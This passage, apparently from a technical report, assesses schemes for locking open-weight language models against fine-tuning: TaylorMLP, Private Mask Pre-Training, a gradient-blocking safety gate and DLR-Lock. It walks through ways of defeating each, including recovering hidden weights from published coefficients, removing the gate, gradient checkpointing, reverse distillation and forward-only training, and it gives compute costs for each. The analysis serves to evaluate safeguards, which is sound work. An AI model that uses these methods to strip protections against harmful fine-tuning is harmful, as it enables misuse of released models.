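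For a single path through the MLP, let z be the value after the first matrix. The output is

y = W × Act(z + b) + c,

where Act is the nonlinear function, W is a weight, and b and c are constants. The developer picks a reference point z₀ in the middle of the range that z covers on a large body of text. Let u = z₀ + b. A Taylor series approximates the function near that point from its derivatives there:

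Act(z + b) ≈ Act(u) + Act′(u)(z − z₀) + Act″(u)(z − z₀)²/2 + …

Multiplying this by W and adding c turns y into a sum of powers of (z − z₀), with the coefficients

Θ₀ = W × Act(u) + c

Θₙ = W × Act⁽ⁿ⁾(u) / n! for n = 1, 2, 3 and so on,

where Act⁽ⁿ⁾ is the nth derivative. The developer publishes z₀ and the coefficients and withholds W, b and c.

For example, let Act be tanh, an S-shaped function whose first derivative is 1 − tanh² and whose second is −2 × tanh × (1 − tanh²). Suppose W is 2, c is 0.1 and tanh(u) is 0.5. The derivatives at u are 0.75 and −0.75, so the coefficients are Θ₀ = 1.1, Θ₁ = 1.5 and Θ₂ = −0.75. When z is 0.1 above z₀, the series gives 1.1 + 0.15 − 0.0075 = 1.2425, and the original formula gives 1.2424.

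Each additional power makes the output more accurate and slower to compute. For Llama-3-8B, Wang and colleagues measured the average score on four benchmarks and the time per token:

| Highest power in the series | Average score | Time per token, relative to the original |
|---|---|---|
| Original weights | 44.0% | 1 |
| 0 | 20.7% | 1.2 |
| 2 | 43.4% | 2.2 |
| 4 | 44.0% | 4.3 |
| 8 | 44.1% | 10.5 |

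They also argued that TaylorMLP blocks LoRA because LoRA needs the original weights. This is wrong, because adapters need only a gradient that passes through the frozen layer, and TaylorMLP's polynomial is easy to differentiate. In the example, the derivative of y with respect to z is 1.5 − 1.5(z − z₀), which is 1.35 at the same point, close to the exact value of 1.347. An attacker can pass that gradient back to adapters elsewhere in the model, much as QLoRA passes gradients back through frozen four-bit weights.

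The experiments did not test an attacker who keeps the downloaded coefficients, although a real attacker would have no reason to discard them. Wang and colleagues replaced the hidden weights with random numbers and then fine-tuned the model on benchmark questions. Mistral-7B's average score fell from 46.1% to 7.8%, and it got 12% on MMLU, where guessing would get about 25%. Distillation into a Llama-3-8B with the same kind of random replacement also failed, leaving a perplexity of 257 on Wikipedia text, compared with 12.7 for the original. Both results show that it is hard to relearn a billion weights from scratch.

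### Recovering the weights from two coefficients

Yang and colleagues noticed that W appears in every coefficient, so dividing one coefficient by another cancels it. For any two powers m and n above zero,

(m! × Θₘ) / (n! × Θₙ) = Act⁽ᵐ⁾(u) / Act⁽ⁿ⁾(u).

The right-hand side depends only on the hidden offset u. The attacker knows the function Act and both coefficients, and can usually solve for u.

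With tanh, the ratio 2Θ₂/Θ₁ equals −2 × tanh(u). The published coefficients 1.5 and −0.75 give a ratio of −1, so tanh(u) is 0.5. The first derivative at u is therefore 0.75, and W is 1.5/0.75 = 2. Then c is 1.1 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.1, and b is u − z₀.

Language models mostly use other functions, such as SiLU and GELU, and for these the attacker solves the equation numerically. Yang and colleagues did this for six models, from OPT-125M to Llama 2 13B. They recovered between 99.76% and 100% of the hidden weights to within 1% of their true values. The attack on the largest model took 571 seconds on a 20-core computer without a GPU, and renting a similar machine for that long would cost about $0.22. The few failures came from unusual weights for which rounding errors made the ratio unreliable.

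Publishing fewer coefficients would not help. With only Θ₀, the layer returns the same output for every input, which is why Llama-3-8B's score fell to 20.7%. A useful release must include higher-power terms, and two of those are generally enough for the attack. TaylorMLP's locking factor is therefore about 1. Yang and colleagues add that a developer cannot easily switch to another scheme after publishing a model in this form, because the released copies remain vulnerable.

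### Private Mask Pre-Training: hiding which weights the developer trained

A different team, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Building Non-Fine-Tunable Foundation Models*, proposed publishing the true weights but keeping a secret about how the developer trained them. Private Mask Pre-Training has four steps:

1. The developer trains the model briefly and ranks all its weights at each step by the size of their gradients.
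2. Once the top 70% has stayed nearly the same for five steps in a row, the developer fixes that set as the mask.
3. The rest of pre-training updates only the weights in the mask. The other 30% keep their random starting values but still take part in every computation.
4. The developer publishes all the weights and keeps the mask private.

Someone who fine-tunes the model without the mask will change all the weights, including the random ones that the trained weights have adapted to. Wang and colleagues argue that the pre-training loss is flat along the trained weights and steep along the random ones, so ordinary fine-tuning steps damage the model.

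The mathematical argument has a gap. A step of length t along an untrained direction changes the pre-training loss by about st + ht²/2, where s is the slope and h is the curvature. Wang and colleagues assume that h is positive. But pre-training never minimized the loss in that direction, so s may not be zero, and if it isn't, the first term outweighs the second for small steps. If s is −1 and h is 10, a step of 0.01 lowers the loss by 0.0095. Wang and colleagues acknowledge in their proof sketch that the first term can have either sign. They also measure the benefit of fine-tuning by the loss on the pre-training data, whereas an attacker cares about the new task.

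Wang and colleagues tested GPT-2 and TinyLlama, a design with 1.1 billion parameters, on GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks. These are averages of the nine scores they report for each model:

| Model and pre-training | Before fine-tuning | After training adapters | After training all weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, ordinary | 42.1 | 54.0 | 51.2 |
| GPT-2, private mask | 42.0 | 47.0 | 44.2 |
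| TinyLlama, ordinary | 38.4 | 66.4 | 68.6 |
| TinyLlama, private mask | 42.2 | 58.8 | 59.6 |

The mask reduced the benefit of fine-tuning but did not eliminate it. Adapters raised TinyLlama's average by 28.0 points with ordinary pre-training and by 16.6 points with the mask. On SST-2, a test of sorting film reviews into positive and negative, the masked TinyLlama improved from 51% to 72%, while the ordinary one reached 81%. Wang and colleagues report that training longer or at other common learning rates did not close the gap.

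It is less clear that the mask leaves the model's abilities intact. Sakamoto and colleagues object that the scores before fine-tuning are near chance with or without the mask. Both versions of GPT-2 scored exactly 50% on SST-2, which has two possible answers, and about 35% on MNLI, which has three, so the mask had little ability to damage. Pre-training used 164 million tokens (20,000 updates of 32 sequences with 256 tokens each), or about one token for every seven of TinyLlama's parameters.

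It is also doubtful that the mask would stay secret. Wang and colleagues assume an attacker who knows neither the share of weights in the mask nor what gradients in such a model typically look like. They show that the gradient sizes of trained and untrained weights overlap, but their graph leaves out gradients close to zero, most of which belong to untrained weights. Those gradients would be an obvious place for an attacker to start. Sakamoto and colleagues suggest that the sizes of the weights or the curvature of the loss could also reveal the mask. An attacker who could regenerate the random starting values could find the mask just by checking which weights had never changed.

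The developer is also meant to give the mask to authorized users, who can then train only the weights inside it. In the TinyLlama tests, training with the mask worked at least as well as fine-tuning without it. But any of those users could pass the mask on.

### A gate that blocks gradients from harmful examples

*Gradient Immunity* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) proposed a narrower defence, the Unidirectional Safety Gate. It aims to block training on harmful examples while leaving the model trainable on everything else. The gate sits after the last transformer layer, so every gradient must pass through it to reach the layers below.

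The gate's first module multiplies the hidden state h, a row of numbers, by the single number hWhᵀ. The developer chooses a fixed matrix W that makes hW close to zero on a set of harmful examples. Every term of the module's gradient contains hW or hWᵀ, so the gradient is nearly zero for those examples. A second module then restores h to its original size, so the model's output hardly changes.

Suppose hWhᵀ is the square of the second number in h. For the harmful state (1, 0.01), the first module multiplies by 0.0001 and returns (0.0001, 0.000001). The second module can take the cube root of 0.000001 to get 0.01, square that to get the multiplier, and divide both numbers by it to recover (1, 0.01).

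But two modules that together return their own input have a combined derivative of 1, so by the chain rule the second should enlarge the gradient as much as the first shrinks it. In practice, Huang and colleagues use a threshold that stops the gradient in the backward pass when a hidden state falls in the protected region. An attacker with full control of the file could delete both modules, just as they could delete SpecDef's compensating layers, or treat them as the identity function in the backward pass.

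Huang and colleagues exclude such attacks by assuming that the developer protects the gate by some other means, such as encryption. Their attacker fine-tunes the rest of the model with one GPU and about 100 harmful examples. In all six combinations of model and dataset, harmful requests succeeded about as often after this fine-tuning as before release. The gate can therefore supplement a release in which part of the model is protected, but it can't lock weights that people can freely edit.

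### DLR-Lock: replacing each MLP with a deep chain

DLR-Lock, developed at Apple, does not depend on a secret or on a removable part. It replaces every MLP with a chain of thin layers, each of which computes

hᵢ₊₁ = hᵢ + αᵢ × Uᵢ × σ(Vᵢ × norm(hᵢ)).

Here h is the row of numbers that represents a token, and norm rescales it to a standard size. The matrix V compresses the result to a few numbers, σ is a nonlinear function, U expands its output to full length, and α is a learned scale. In Qwen3-0.6B, h has 1,024 numbers and V compresses them to 32. A chain of 141 such layers has no more weights than the original MLP. The model has 28 MLPs, so the locked version has nearly 4,000 thin layers.

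A chain of three simple layers shows why this affects training more than inference. Let each layer replace h with h + 0.1h². Starting from 1, the values are 1, 1.1, 1.221 and about 1.370. The derivative of a layer is 1 + 0.2h, so the derivative through the whole chain is

(1 + 0.2 × 1) × (1 + 0.2 × 1.1) × (1 + 0.2 × 1.221) ≈ 1.82.

The backward pass needs all three values that inference could discard. If each layer only multiplied h by 1.1, the derivative would be 1.1³ for any input, and a gradient could pass through frozen layers without stored values. DLR-Lock's rescaling step prevents this because its derivative depends on all 1,024 numbers in h.

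The developer builds the chains in two phases. The first trains each chain separately to imitate the MLP it replaces. The second trains all the chains together to match the original model's output probabilities, which corrects small errors that build up across the model. After the first phase alone, Qwen3-0.6B's perplexity on Wikipedia text was 182, compared with 21.5 for the original. The second phase lowered it to 23.4.

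### Gradient checkpointing

An attacker can avoid most of the memory use by recomputing activations during the backward pass, a technique called gradient checkpointing. In a chain of 144 layers, for example, the forward pass could store every twelfth activation. The backward pass would then recompute the others twelve layers at a time, holding about 24 activations at once instead of 144.

Training normally takes about six arithmetic operations per weight for each token, two in the forward pass and four in the backward pass. Checkpointing adds roughly one more forward pass, which raises the total to eight, an increase of a third.

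Sakamoto and colleagues measured training memory on an 80 GB H100 with 8,192 tokens per step. The locked Qwen3-0.6B ran out of memory without checkpointing but peaked at 31.8 GB with it, less than the 37.6 GB the original model needed without checkpointing. This standard technique therefore removes the memory barrier for a model of this size, and the lock can hinder training only through slower steps and poorer learning.

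### What the lock costs ordinary users

Locking lowered benchmark scores, and the largest model lost the most on MMLU. ARC-Challenge consists of school science questions, and HellaSwag tests whether a model can pick a sensible continuation of a text:

| Model | MMLU, original → locked | ARC-Challenge | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 40.3% → 36.8% | 33.7% → 29.0% | 47.3% → 43.5% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 55.4% → 48.5% | 43.0% → 38.9% | 60.4% → 56.2% |
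| Qwen3-8B | 73.0% → 58.1% | 56.7% → 49.7% | 74.9% → 70.1% |

Sakamoto and colleagues give two reasons for these losses. All three models received the same 0.82 billion tokens of training in the second phase, which is relatively little for the largest model. The researchers also had to use public web text because Qwen's own training data is private. Tripling the second phase brought the smallest model's Wikipedia perplexity back to the original 21.5, but the researchers do not report whether its benchmark scores also recovered.

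A developer locking its own model could use the original training data. To imitate this, Sakamoto and colleagues pre-trained three models of similar sizes on 140 billion tokens each and locked them with the same data. On the benchmarks where these models were clearly better than chance, locking lowered scores by at most 1.7 points. But their MMLU scores were near chance before locking, so the comparison can't show whether better data would prevent the 15-point loss in Qwen3-8B.

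Inference is also slower, because the thin layers must run one after another. Sakamoto and colleagues wrote a custom GPU program to reduce the delay. With it, the locked Qwen3-8B took 5.9 times as long as the original to process a single 128-token prompt, 3.5 times as long for 1,024 tokens, and 1.2 times as long for about 32,000. Using a chain of 17 layers instead of 143 cut the overhead to between 2% and 9% in tests on large batches.

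These figures are for reading prompts. When a model writes a reply to one user, it handles one token at a time, and each token goes through the whole chain. The delay for short prompts is therefore probably the better guide to how slowly the model would write.

### What the lock costs the fine-tuner

In their main test, Sakamoto and colleagues fine-tuned the original and locked versions of Qwen3-0.6B on 41 million tokens of Wikipedia text, using four learning rates with three random seeds each. The best loss was 2.50 for the locked model and 2.34 for the original. The locked model needed 4.8 times as many tokens as the original to reach a loss of 2.50. It also needed checkpointing, which increased the arithmetic operations (FLOPs) per token by a third, so it required 4.8 × 4/3 = 6.4 times as many FLOPs in total.

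The locked model took 109 times as much GPU time to train as the original, but that was with uncompiled code, in which the chains launch thousands of tiny GPU operations, each with its own delay. A training step took 5.33 seconds, compared with 0.22 seconds for the original, a factor of 24. Compiling the code reduced these times to 1.00 and 0.19 seconds, a factor of 5.3. Because the locked model also needed 4.8 times as many tokens, its total GPU time with compiled code would be about 25 times the original's.

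An attacker might reduce this further by writing a custom program for the backward pass, but Sakamoto and colleagues expect the savings to be limited. Their fast forward program keeps h in the GPU's small on-chip memory throughout, while a backward pass has to write out and read back many values for each layer. For direct fine-tuning on this task, the factor is therefore between 6.4, which counts only arithmetic, and about 25.

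It varies greatly between tasks. For the three models pre-trained from scratch, this table shows how many times as many tokens the locked version needed to reach its best loss (for film reviews, how many times as many steps to reach 90% accuracy):

| Training data | 0.6 billion | 1.7 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia text | 2.5 | 3.1 | 2.4 |
| Alpaca instructions | 5.2 | 2.2 | 1.5 |
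| BeaverTails harmful replies | 3.2 | 2.2 | 1.9 |
| Mathematical reasoning | 1.8 | 1.7 | 1.6 |
| Source code | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Film reviews | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.9 |

The locking factor has to hold for every task, so it can be no higher than the weakest result. On film reviews, the locked models learned in about as many steps as the originals, so they were harder to train only because each step took more compute. The ratios for mathematics and code are also low, which matters if the goal is to keep people from training agents, since many agents write code. The BeaverTails test measured how well the model predicted harmful replies, but Sakamoto and colleagues did not check whether it then wrote more of them.

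### Adapters and other shortcuts

Adapters reduce the memory needed for optimizer state, but their gradients must still pass through the chains. Sakamoto and colleagues added rank-16 adapters to the attention layers of the locked Qwen3-0.6B and froze everything else. Without checkpointing, every run failed for lack of memory. At 8,192 tokens per step, storing the values of h alone in 16 bits takes about 66 GB. With checkpointing, the best loss was 2.64, worse than the 2.50 from training all the locked model's weights.

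Adding adapters to the chains themselves saves little. A rank-16 adapter for a matrix of 32 by 1,024 numbers has 16,896 numbers, more than half of the 32,768 in the matrix.

The attacker could also leave the chains out of the backward pass. Sakamoto and colleagues argue that this would bias the gradients and make training worse. A more promising variant would use an approximation of each chain that takes little compute, only in the backward pass, as Athalye and colleagues did against PixelDefend. Sakamoto and colleagues do not report testing this attack.

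### Reverse distillation

The most serious attack reverses the locking procedure. The attacker keeps the attention layers and other unchanged parts, replaces each chain with an ordinary MLP with random weights, and trains the MLPs to imitate the chains. The attacker then trains the whole new model to match the locked model's outputs. This only requires running the locked model forwards, so the attacker avoids its resource-intensive backward pass.

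For Qwen3-0.6B, the attack run that reached the best range of perplexity with the least computation took 7.5 × 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations, about 50 times as many as fine-tuning the original model once. Locking the model had taken 6.3 × 10¹⁸, so breaking the lock takes only about 20% more computation than creating it. A good cipher, by contrast, takes little computation to apply and an enormous amount to break. At 40% of an H100's peak speed, the attack would take about five hours on one GPU, plus the time needed to run the locked model as the teacher.

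A complete recovery would take more computation than these runs used, since perplexity was still falling when they ended. An attacker may also lack the text that the developer used for locking. With four times the computation, recovery using that text reached a perplexity of 15.2, while recovery using C4, a public collection of web pages, reached 15.7 with the cleaned version and 16.1 with the raw one. The attacker also cannot tell when an MLP is close to the original, because the second phase of locking changes the chains so that they compensate for one another's errors.

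Recovery takes about as much arithmetic as 50 ordinary runs, while fine-tuning the locked model directly takes as much as 6.4, so recovery makes no sense for someone who wants to adapt the model once. But it has to be done only once, so ten adaptations take the equivalent of 60 runs with recovery (50 + 10) and 64 without it. If the attacker publishes the recovered model and a thousand people adapt it, recovery adds the equivalent of 0.05 runs per person, and the effective locking factor falls to about 1.05.

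That calculation assumes that the recovered model learns as easily as the original, which may not be true. In a separate experiment with their own 1.7-billion-parameter model, Sakamoto and colleagues replaced each MLP with a single wide layer instead of a chain. When fine-tuned, this version levelled off at about the same loss as one with 142-layer chains. So the depth of the chains makes each step slower, but something else keeps the loss high. Sakamoto and colleagues attribute the high loss to the mismatch between the new layers and the original design. Layers trained by imitation may instead be harder to fine-tune, in which case a recovered model could have the same weakness. Sakamoto and colleagues measured the perplexity of the recovered models but do not report fine-tuning them.

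### Reinforcement learning and agents

Every DLR-Lock experiment used supervised training on fixed examples. None used reinforcement learning or taught a model to use tools, and neither did the tests of TaylorMLP, Private Mask Pre-Training and the Unidirectional Safety Gate.

The lock could be weaker against reinforcement learning, because most of the training time is spent generating attempts, which needs no backward pass. Suppose a training run on the original model takes 100 hours, 70 for generating attempts and 30 for computing updates. If the updates take 5.3 times as long on the locked model and generation takes no longer, the total is about 229 hours, 2.3 times the original. Slower generation would raise that total, but it would also slow the model down for ordinary users.

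The lock could also be stronger than this suggests. The locked Qwen3-0.6B diverged at a learning rate that the original tolerated, and reinforcement learning can become unstable even on ordinary models. But at the same rate, the 1.7-billion-parameter version recovered from a brief spike and reached its best loss.

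## Experiments: changing behaviour without gradients or without the weights

Suppose a released model blocked backpropagation completely. People who can run it would still have ways to change what it does, depending on their access:

| What the attacker can do | Methods |
|---|---|
| Run the model and change its weights | Zeroth-order training, evolution strategies |
| See the probability of each possible next token | Steering with a smaller model |
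| See only the text it writes | Prompt optimization, agent programs, distillation |

The methods lower in the table also work for attackers with more access.

### Estimating a gradient from two forward passes

Zeroth-order training nudges all the weights in a random direction and measures the loss, then nudges them the opposite way and measures it again. Let w be the weights, g the true gradient and ε a small number. Let z be a list of random numbers, one per weight, with mean 0 and variance 1. For small ε,

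L(w + εz) ≈ L(w) + ε(z·g) + ε²c

L(w − εz) ≈ L(w) − ε(z·g) + ε²c

where z·g multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results, and c depends on the curvature along z. Subtracting the second line from the first cancels L(w) and c, so

(L(w + εz) − L(w − εz)) / 2ε ≈ z·g.

The gradient estimate is this number times z. Averaged over many random z, it equals g.

The two-weight network had w₁ = 0.5, w₂ = 3, an input of 2 and a correct answer of 5. Its true derivatives were −24 for w₁ and −4 for w₂. With z = (1, −1) and ε = 0.01, the loss is 3.803 at weights (0.51, 2.99) and 4.203 at (0.49, 3.01). Dividing the difference of −0.400 by 2ε, or 0.02, gives −20. Multiplying that by z gives estimated derivatives of −20 and +20. A step with a learning rate of 0.01 moves w₁ to 0.7 and w₂ to 2.8. The loss falls from 4 to about 1.17, even though w₂ moved the wrong way. With z = (1, 1), the estimate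 would have been −28 for both weights. The two estimates average to the true derivatives, −24 and −4.

This method doesn't need stored activations or derivatives through any layer, so it works even if the software has no backward pass. But it follows the same gradient as ordinary training, so a very steep loss, like the one SpecDef creates, still forces small steps.

### MeZO and the number of passes

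*Fine-Tuning Language Models with Just Forward Passes* (Malladi, Gao and colleagues, 2023) applied this estimate to large language models. Its method, MeZO, stores only the random seed and regenerates z when needed, so training takes about as much memory as inference. On one 80 GB GPU, MeZO could train a model with 30 billion parameters, compared with 2.7 billion using backpropagation and Adam. On a 13-billion-parameter model, MeZO beat Adam or came within 1% of it on 7 of 11 language tasks, using a twelfth of the memory.

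MeZO took 20,000 steps of two passes each, while Adam took 625 steps. Measurements in *Fine-tuning Quantized Neural Networks with Zeroth-order Optimization* (Shang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) imply that MeZO needs about 46 times as many arithmetic operations as gradient-based fine-tuning on models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Training the DLR-Lock version of Qwen3-0.6B directly took only 6.4 times as many operations as training the original, so an attacker facing that lock would have little reason to use MeZO unless they had very little memory. MeZO can still take less GPU time than Adam. Malladi and colleagues needed half as many GPU-hours with it for the 30-billion-parameter model, though they caution that this depends on the implementation.

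In theory, MeZO should be far slower than it is. With d weights, its gradient estimate's average squared length is about d times that of the true gradient, which suggests a learning rate d times smaller. Malladi and colleagues explain its success by assuming that a pretrained model's loss curves noticeably in only a few directions. The slowdown then depends on the number of those directions, not the number of weights. They did not measure this in a large model. They also found that MeZO worked only with prompts, which make a task resemble the text the model saw in pre-training. MeZO may therefore be much better at strengthening abilities a model almost has than at teaching unfamiliar ones.

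Anyone with the original weights can rebuild the finished model from the seed and one number per step. For a 66-billion-parameter model, the seed and these numbers take up less than 0.1 megabytes, so they are even easier to share than a one-bit adapter.

Later versions of MeZO improve its results modestly. *AdaMeZO* (2026), which adds Adam-style adjustments, reports average gains of 1.2 and 1.7 percentage points on two small models.

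### Forward-only training of quantized models

Shang and colleagues leave the four-bit codes alone and perturb the scales that convert them into ordinary numbers. These are results for Llama-3.1-8B on four of their five tests:

| Training | Memory | Film reviews (SST-2) | Logical inference (RTE) | Yes/no questions (BoolQ) | Reading comprehension (SQuAD) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-bit, not trained | – | 58.7 | 50.2 | 65.0 | 59.2 |
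| Four-bit, their method (QZO) | 6.3 GB | 93.0 | 66.8 | 78.2 | 88.3 |
| 16-bit, MeZO | 20.5 GB | 92.5 | 70.0 | 83.4 | 86.9 |
| 16-bit, gradients | 31.9 GB | 93.7 | 71.5 | 83.4 | 84.9 |

The gradient-based runs used plain gradient descent instead of Adam, so their results may understate what backpropagation can achieve. QZO also took 20,000 steps, each with two passes. Shang and colleagues list far fewer arithmetic operations for QZO than for MeZO, but their figure for one model is only enough to process about 6,000 tokens, so it can't include all those passes. At two bits, a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 improved from 57.6 to 80.5 on film reviews but only from 55.4 to 59.4 on reading comprehension.

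Xu, Miikkulainen and Qiu (2026), in *Quantized Evolution Strategies*, change the codes themselves. Their method rounds each update to a whole number of codes and adds the remainder to the next update. If each update is 0.2 codes, rounding alone gives zero every time, but with the remainders added, the total reaches about 0.6 on the third step, which rounds to 1. Storing a 16-bit remainder for every weight would take more memory than the four-bit model itself, so the program recomputes the remainders from the seeds and rewards of recent steps.

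The method was tested on Countdown, a puzzle in which the solver combines given numbers arithmetically to reach a target. After 300 rounds, the accuracy of a four-bit Qwen2.5 with 3 billion parameters rose from 2.8% to 31.9%. An earlier forward-only method, *QuZO* (2025), reached 14.3%. The 1.5-billion-parameter model improved from 3.5% to 16.0%, compared with 5.3% using QuZO.

### Evolution strategies at scale

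Quantized Evolution Strategies belongs to a family of methods that try many random changes to the weights in each round, then move the weights towards the changes that earned above-average rewards. The reward can be based on anything a program can score, such as whether an answer is correct.

Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, tried only 30 changes per round, each applied to every weight. On Countdown, the method outperformed two standard reinforcement learning methods, PPO and GRPO, for all seven models tested. It raised Qwen2.5-3B's score from 10.0% to 60.5%, while the best reinforcement learning run reached 32.5%.

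Trying many full-sized changes to the weights is slow because the GPU has to generate or load a separate set of numbers for each one. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (Sarkar, Fellows et al., 2025) presents EGGROLL, a method that builds each change from two thin matrices, like a LoRA adapter. All the variants share the computation with the original weights, and the method runs at up to 91% of the speed of pure inference. The sum of many such changes can still alter a whole matrix.

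Sarkar and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter RWKV-7, an open-weight model with a recurrent design, on 32 GPUs for 12 hours. Its score rose from 7% to 33% on the 2025 AIME and from 11% to 13% on HMMT, both mathematics contests. They considered GRPO infeasible for this model because the Adam optimizer needs too much memory. Training a small language model from scratch, with about a million variants per step, took around 180 times as many GPU-hours as backpropagation.

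In *EGGROLL, Unrolled*, Kaya and Hashemi (2026) reduce the computation further. EGGROLL runs each change in both directions, as in the two-point estimate. Their version runs each change in only one direction and compares its reward with the average reward of the other changes. With this version, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 reached 52.8% on the 500-problem MATH test in about 29 hours on two H100 GPUs, compared with 44.7% for the original EGGROLL. They did not compare either method with gradient-based training.

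*Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026) reports that the kind of training behind these gains can also make a model lose abilities it already had. That could matter more for an agent, which needs many skills at once, than for a model that only solves puzzles.

### Forward-only search for agent behaviour

In *Beyond the Capability Boundary*, Liu, Fan and colleagues (2026) applied zeroth-order search to agents that browse the web and run code. For each difficult question, they attached a separate adapter to a Qwen3 model, perturbed the adapter at random, and ran a whole session with each perturbed version.

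GRPO gets no training signal when every attempt fails, so the researchers used a finer score. After each session, they measured the probability the model assigned to the correct answer, given everything it had read and written. A failed session scored better if it had turned up useful evidence. In one example, 15 rounds reduced the loss from 4.33 to 0.02, raising the average probability of each word fragment in the correct answer from about 1% to 98%.

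The original 4-billion-parameter model succeeded on 6 of 50 difficult questions. It succeeded on 16 with reinforcement learning and 23 with the zeroth-order search. The search used 12 to 15 GB of GPU memory and took about two hours. A simpler gradient-based method, which trained on a fixed failed session, used 21 to 24 GB, took about three hours and succeeded on 7 questions.

Liu and colleagues then used ordinary gradient-based fine-tuning to train a single model on the successful sessions. This raised the 4-billion-parameter model's score from 19.6% to 28.3% on GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require research and tool use. Training on sessions from the original model instead gave only 20.4%, so most of the gain came from the search.

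A lock that blocked backpropagation would prevent this last stage. The attacker would still have a collection of adapters, each fitted to one question. They could try to replace the last stage with a forward-only method, but Liu and colleagues did not test this. They could also use the recorded sessions to train a different model that isn't locked.

### Steering with a smaller model

An attacker who can't change the weights but can see the model's probabilities can combine them with those of a small model. Proxy-tuning, a technique from 2024, uses two copies of a small model and trains only one of them. For each possible next token, the program computes

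p(locked) × p(small, trained) / p(small, untrained)

and rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

Suppose the locked model gives a probability of 0.8 to answering a question immediately and 0.2 to calling a search tool. The untrained small model gives 0.5 to each, and the trained one gives 0.1 and 0.9. The products are 0.8 × 0.1/0.5 = 0.16 and 0.2 × 0.9/0.5 = 0.36. After rescaling, the combined system calls the tool 69% of the time.

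The attacker trains only the small model, so the lock on the large one doesn't increase the computation needed for training. With a 70-billion-parameter model and two 7-billion-parameter copies, generating each token takes about 20% more computation. The method works most directly when the models use the same tokens, as models from one developer often do.

For an agent, the small model would have to determine when to use a tool, while the large one supplied knowledge and language. This might be enough to format tool calls correctly, but it is less likely to be enough to plan a long task, because the small model can correct only the mistakes it can detect.

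### Prompts and agent programs

An attacker who sees only text can still change the instructions or add worked examples to the prompt. In the 13-billion-parameter model that Malladi and colleagues tested, a few examples raised the reading comprehension score from 46.2 to 75.9, compared with 84.7 for MeZO. The model has to process the examples again with each query, so the extra computation comes during use instead of during training.

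In automatic prompt optimization, a program writes and tests instructions. In one version, called a textual gradient, a language model criticizes a failed attempt and proposes a better prompt. *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026), a survey of systems in which several agents work together, finds that reflection, where a model reviews its own work, is the most widely used way to improve such systems. The lessons usually go into a searchable memory outside the model, so the weights don't change.

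To turn the model into an agent, a program can describe the available tools in the prompt, carry out the action the model writes, add the result to the text and run the model again. A common form of this loop is called ReAct. Liu and colleagues compare several systems built on Qwen3-8B:

| System | Kind | GAIA score |
|---|---|---|
| ReAct | Program only | 23.3% |
| Search-o1 | Program only | 21.4% |
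| WebThinker | Program only | 22.3% |
| GRPO | Reinforcement learning | 32.0% |
| ARPO | Reinforcement learning | 38.8% |
| Liu and colleagues' method | Zeroth-order search, then fine-tuning | 47.5% |

Liu and colleagues ran only the first and last systems themselves and took the other scores from earlier papers, so the set-ups differ. Still, the program produced a weak agent without further training, and further training roughly doubled its score. A model without Qwen3's earlier training in tool use would probably do worse in the same loop.

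Repeated attempts help only up to a point. On 304 training questions, the untrained 4-billion-parameter model answered 67 correctly on its first attempt. It solved 102 within eight attempts per question, and no more with 45. Someone who relies on a program therefore depends largely on what the model can already do. This is a serious limit for a small model, but a lock is most valuable for a highly capable model, which may need little more than the program.

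### Distillation and the ceiling on every lock

Distillation works against any form of release that allows free inference. Cheng, Contente and colleagues (2024), in *OML*, prove that no scheme of the kind they study can be perfectly secure against an attacker with unlimited computing power and unlimited queries. They also show how the number of answers needed depends on the accuracy of the copy. If N is at least

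C × (d + log(1/δ)) / ε²,

the copy's average squared error is at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ. Here d measures the complexity of the family of models and C is an unknown constant. Halving the allowed error quadruples the number of answers. The result assumes that the attacker can find the best-fitting model in the family, so it says nothing about how much computation the training takes.

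In Cheng and colleagues' proposed scheme, every query needs the owner's permission, and the owner can limit the number of answers. A model that runs freely on the user's own hardware has no such limit.

If an unlocked copy costs D to make and adapting the original costs a, the attacker never has to pay more than about D + a. This makes the locking factor κ at most

(D + a) / a = 1 + D/a,

provided that the copy is as easy to adapt as the original. Suppose D is about the cost of pre-training, as Sakamoto and colleagues estimate, and that pre-training takes a million GPU-hours. For an adaptation that takes 100 GPU-hours, κ could be as high as about 10,000. For an agent-training run that takes 100,000, it could be no higher than 11. A lock can therefore multiply the cost of small adaptations by much more than that of large ones.

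The ceiling matters little to an attacker who lacks the compute to reach it. A lock with a factor of 100 would raise the 100-hour adaptation to 10,000 GPU-hours, which would stop someone who has only 5,000. Distilling the whole model would take even more. Some locks also allow recovery with much less compute than that. With DLR-Lock, reverse distillation took about as much arithmetic as 50 ordinary fine-tuning runs.

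An attacker may not need to copy the whole model. They could run the locked model in an agent program, keep the sessions that succeed and train an existing open-weight model on them. Liu and colleagues compare their method with small agents trained on sessions that larger models generated. One of these agents, WebDancer, is built on Qwen2.5-7B and scored 31.0% on GAIA, while Qwen2.5-7B in a ReAct loop scored 18.4%. The open-weight model won't gain everything the locked model knows, but it can learn how to use tools, and backpropagation works on it as usual.

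### Which methods could produce an agent

The most direct way to turn a tool-like model into an agent is to put it in a program that gives it tools and memory. This works with any release that lets people run the model freely, even if training is locked. Distilling successful sessions into another model can produce a better agent, but the result also depends on how capable that model is.

The evidence for forward-only training of the locked model itself is weaker. MeZO and QZO have worked mainly on classification and short answers, and the large evolution-strategy runs have worked mainly on mathematics and number puzzles. Liu and colleagues come closest to agent training, but they needed gradients to combine what the search had found, and they started from models that could already use tools. If a developer could block backpropagation, training a strong agent directly in the locked weights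 would probably be considerably harder, but an attacker whose locked model was already capable might not need to change its weights.

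## Field evidence: models released only in quantized or compiled form

Several AI models have reached the public only as low-bit or compiled files, at least for a time. People who wanted to modify them had to start from those files, so the releases are natural experiments. Low-bit files hardly delayed anyone. The first fine-tuned version of a leaked five-bit model appeared after about three days. Compiled files caused more trouble. An automatic tool converted most of the small models in a sample of phone apps back to a form that allows backpropagation, but two hobbyist attempts to convert a compiled language model from Google had not produced a working copy when Google published the ordinary weights 37 days later.

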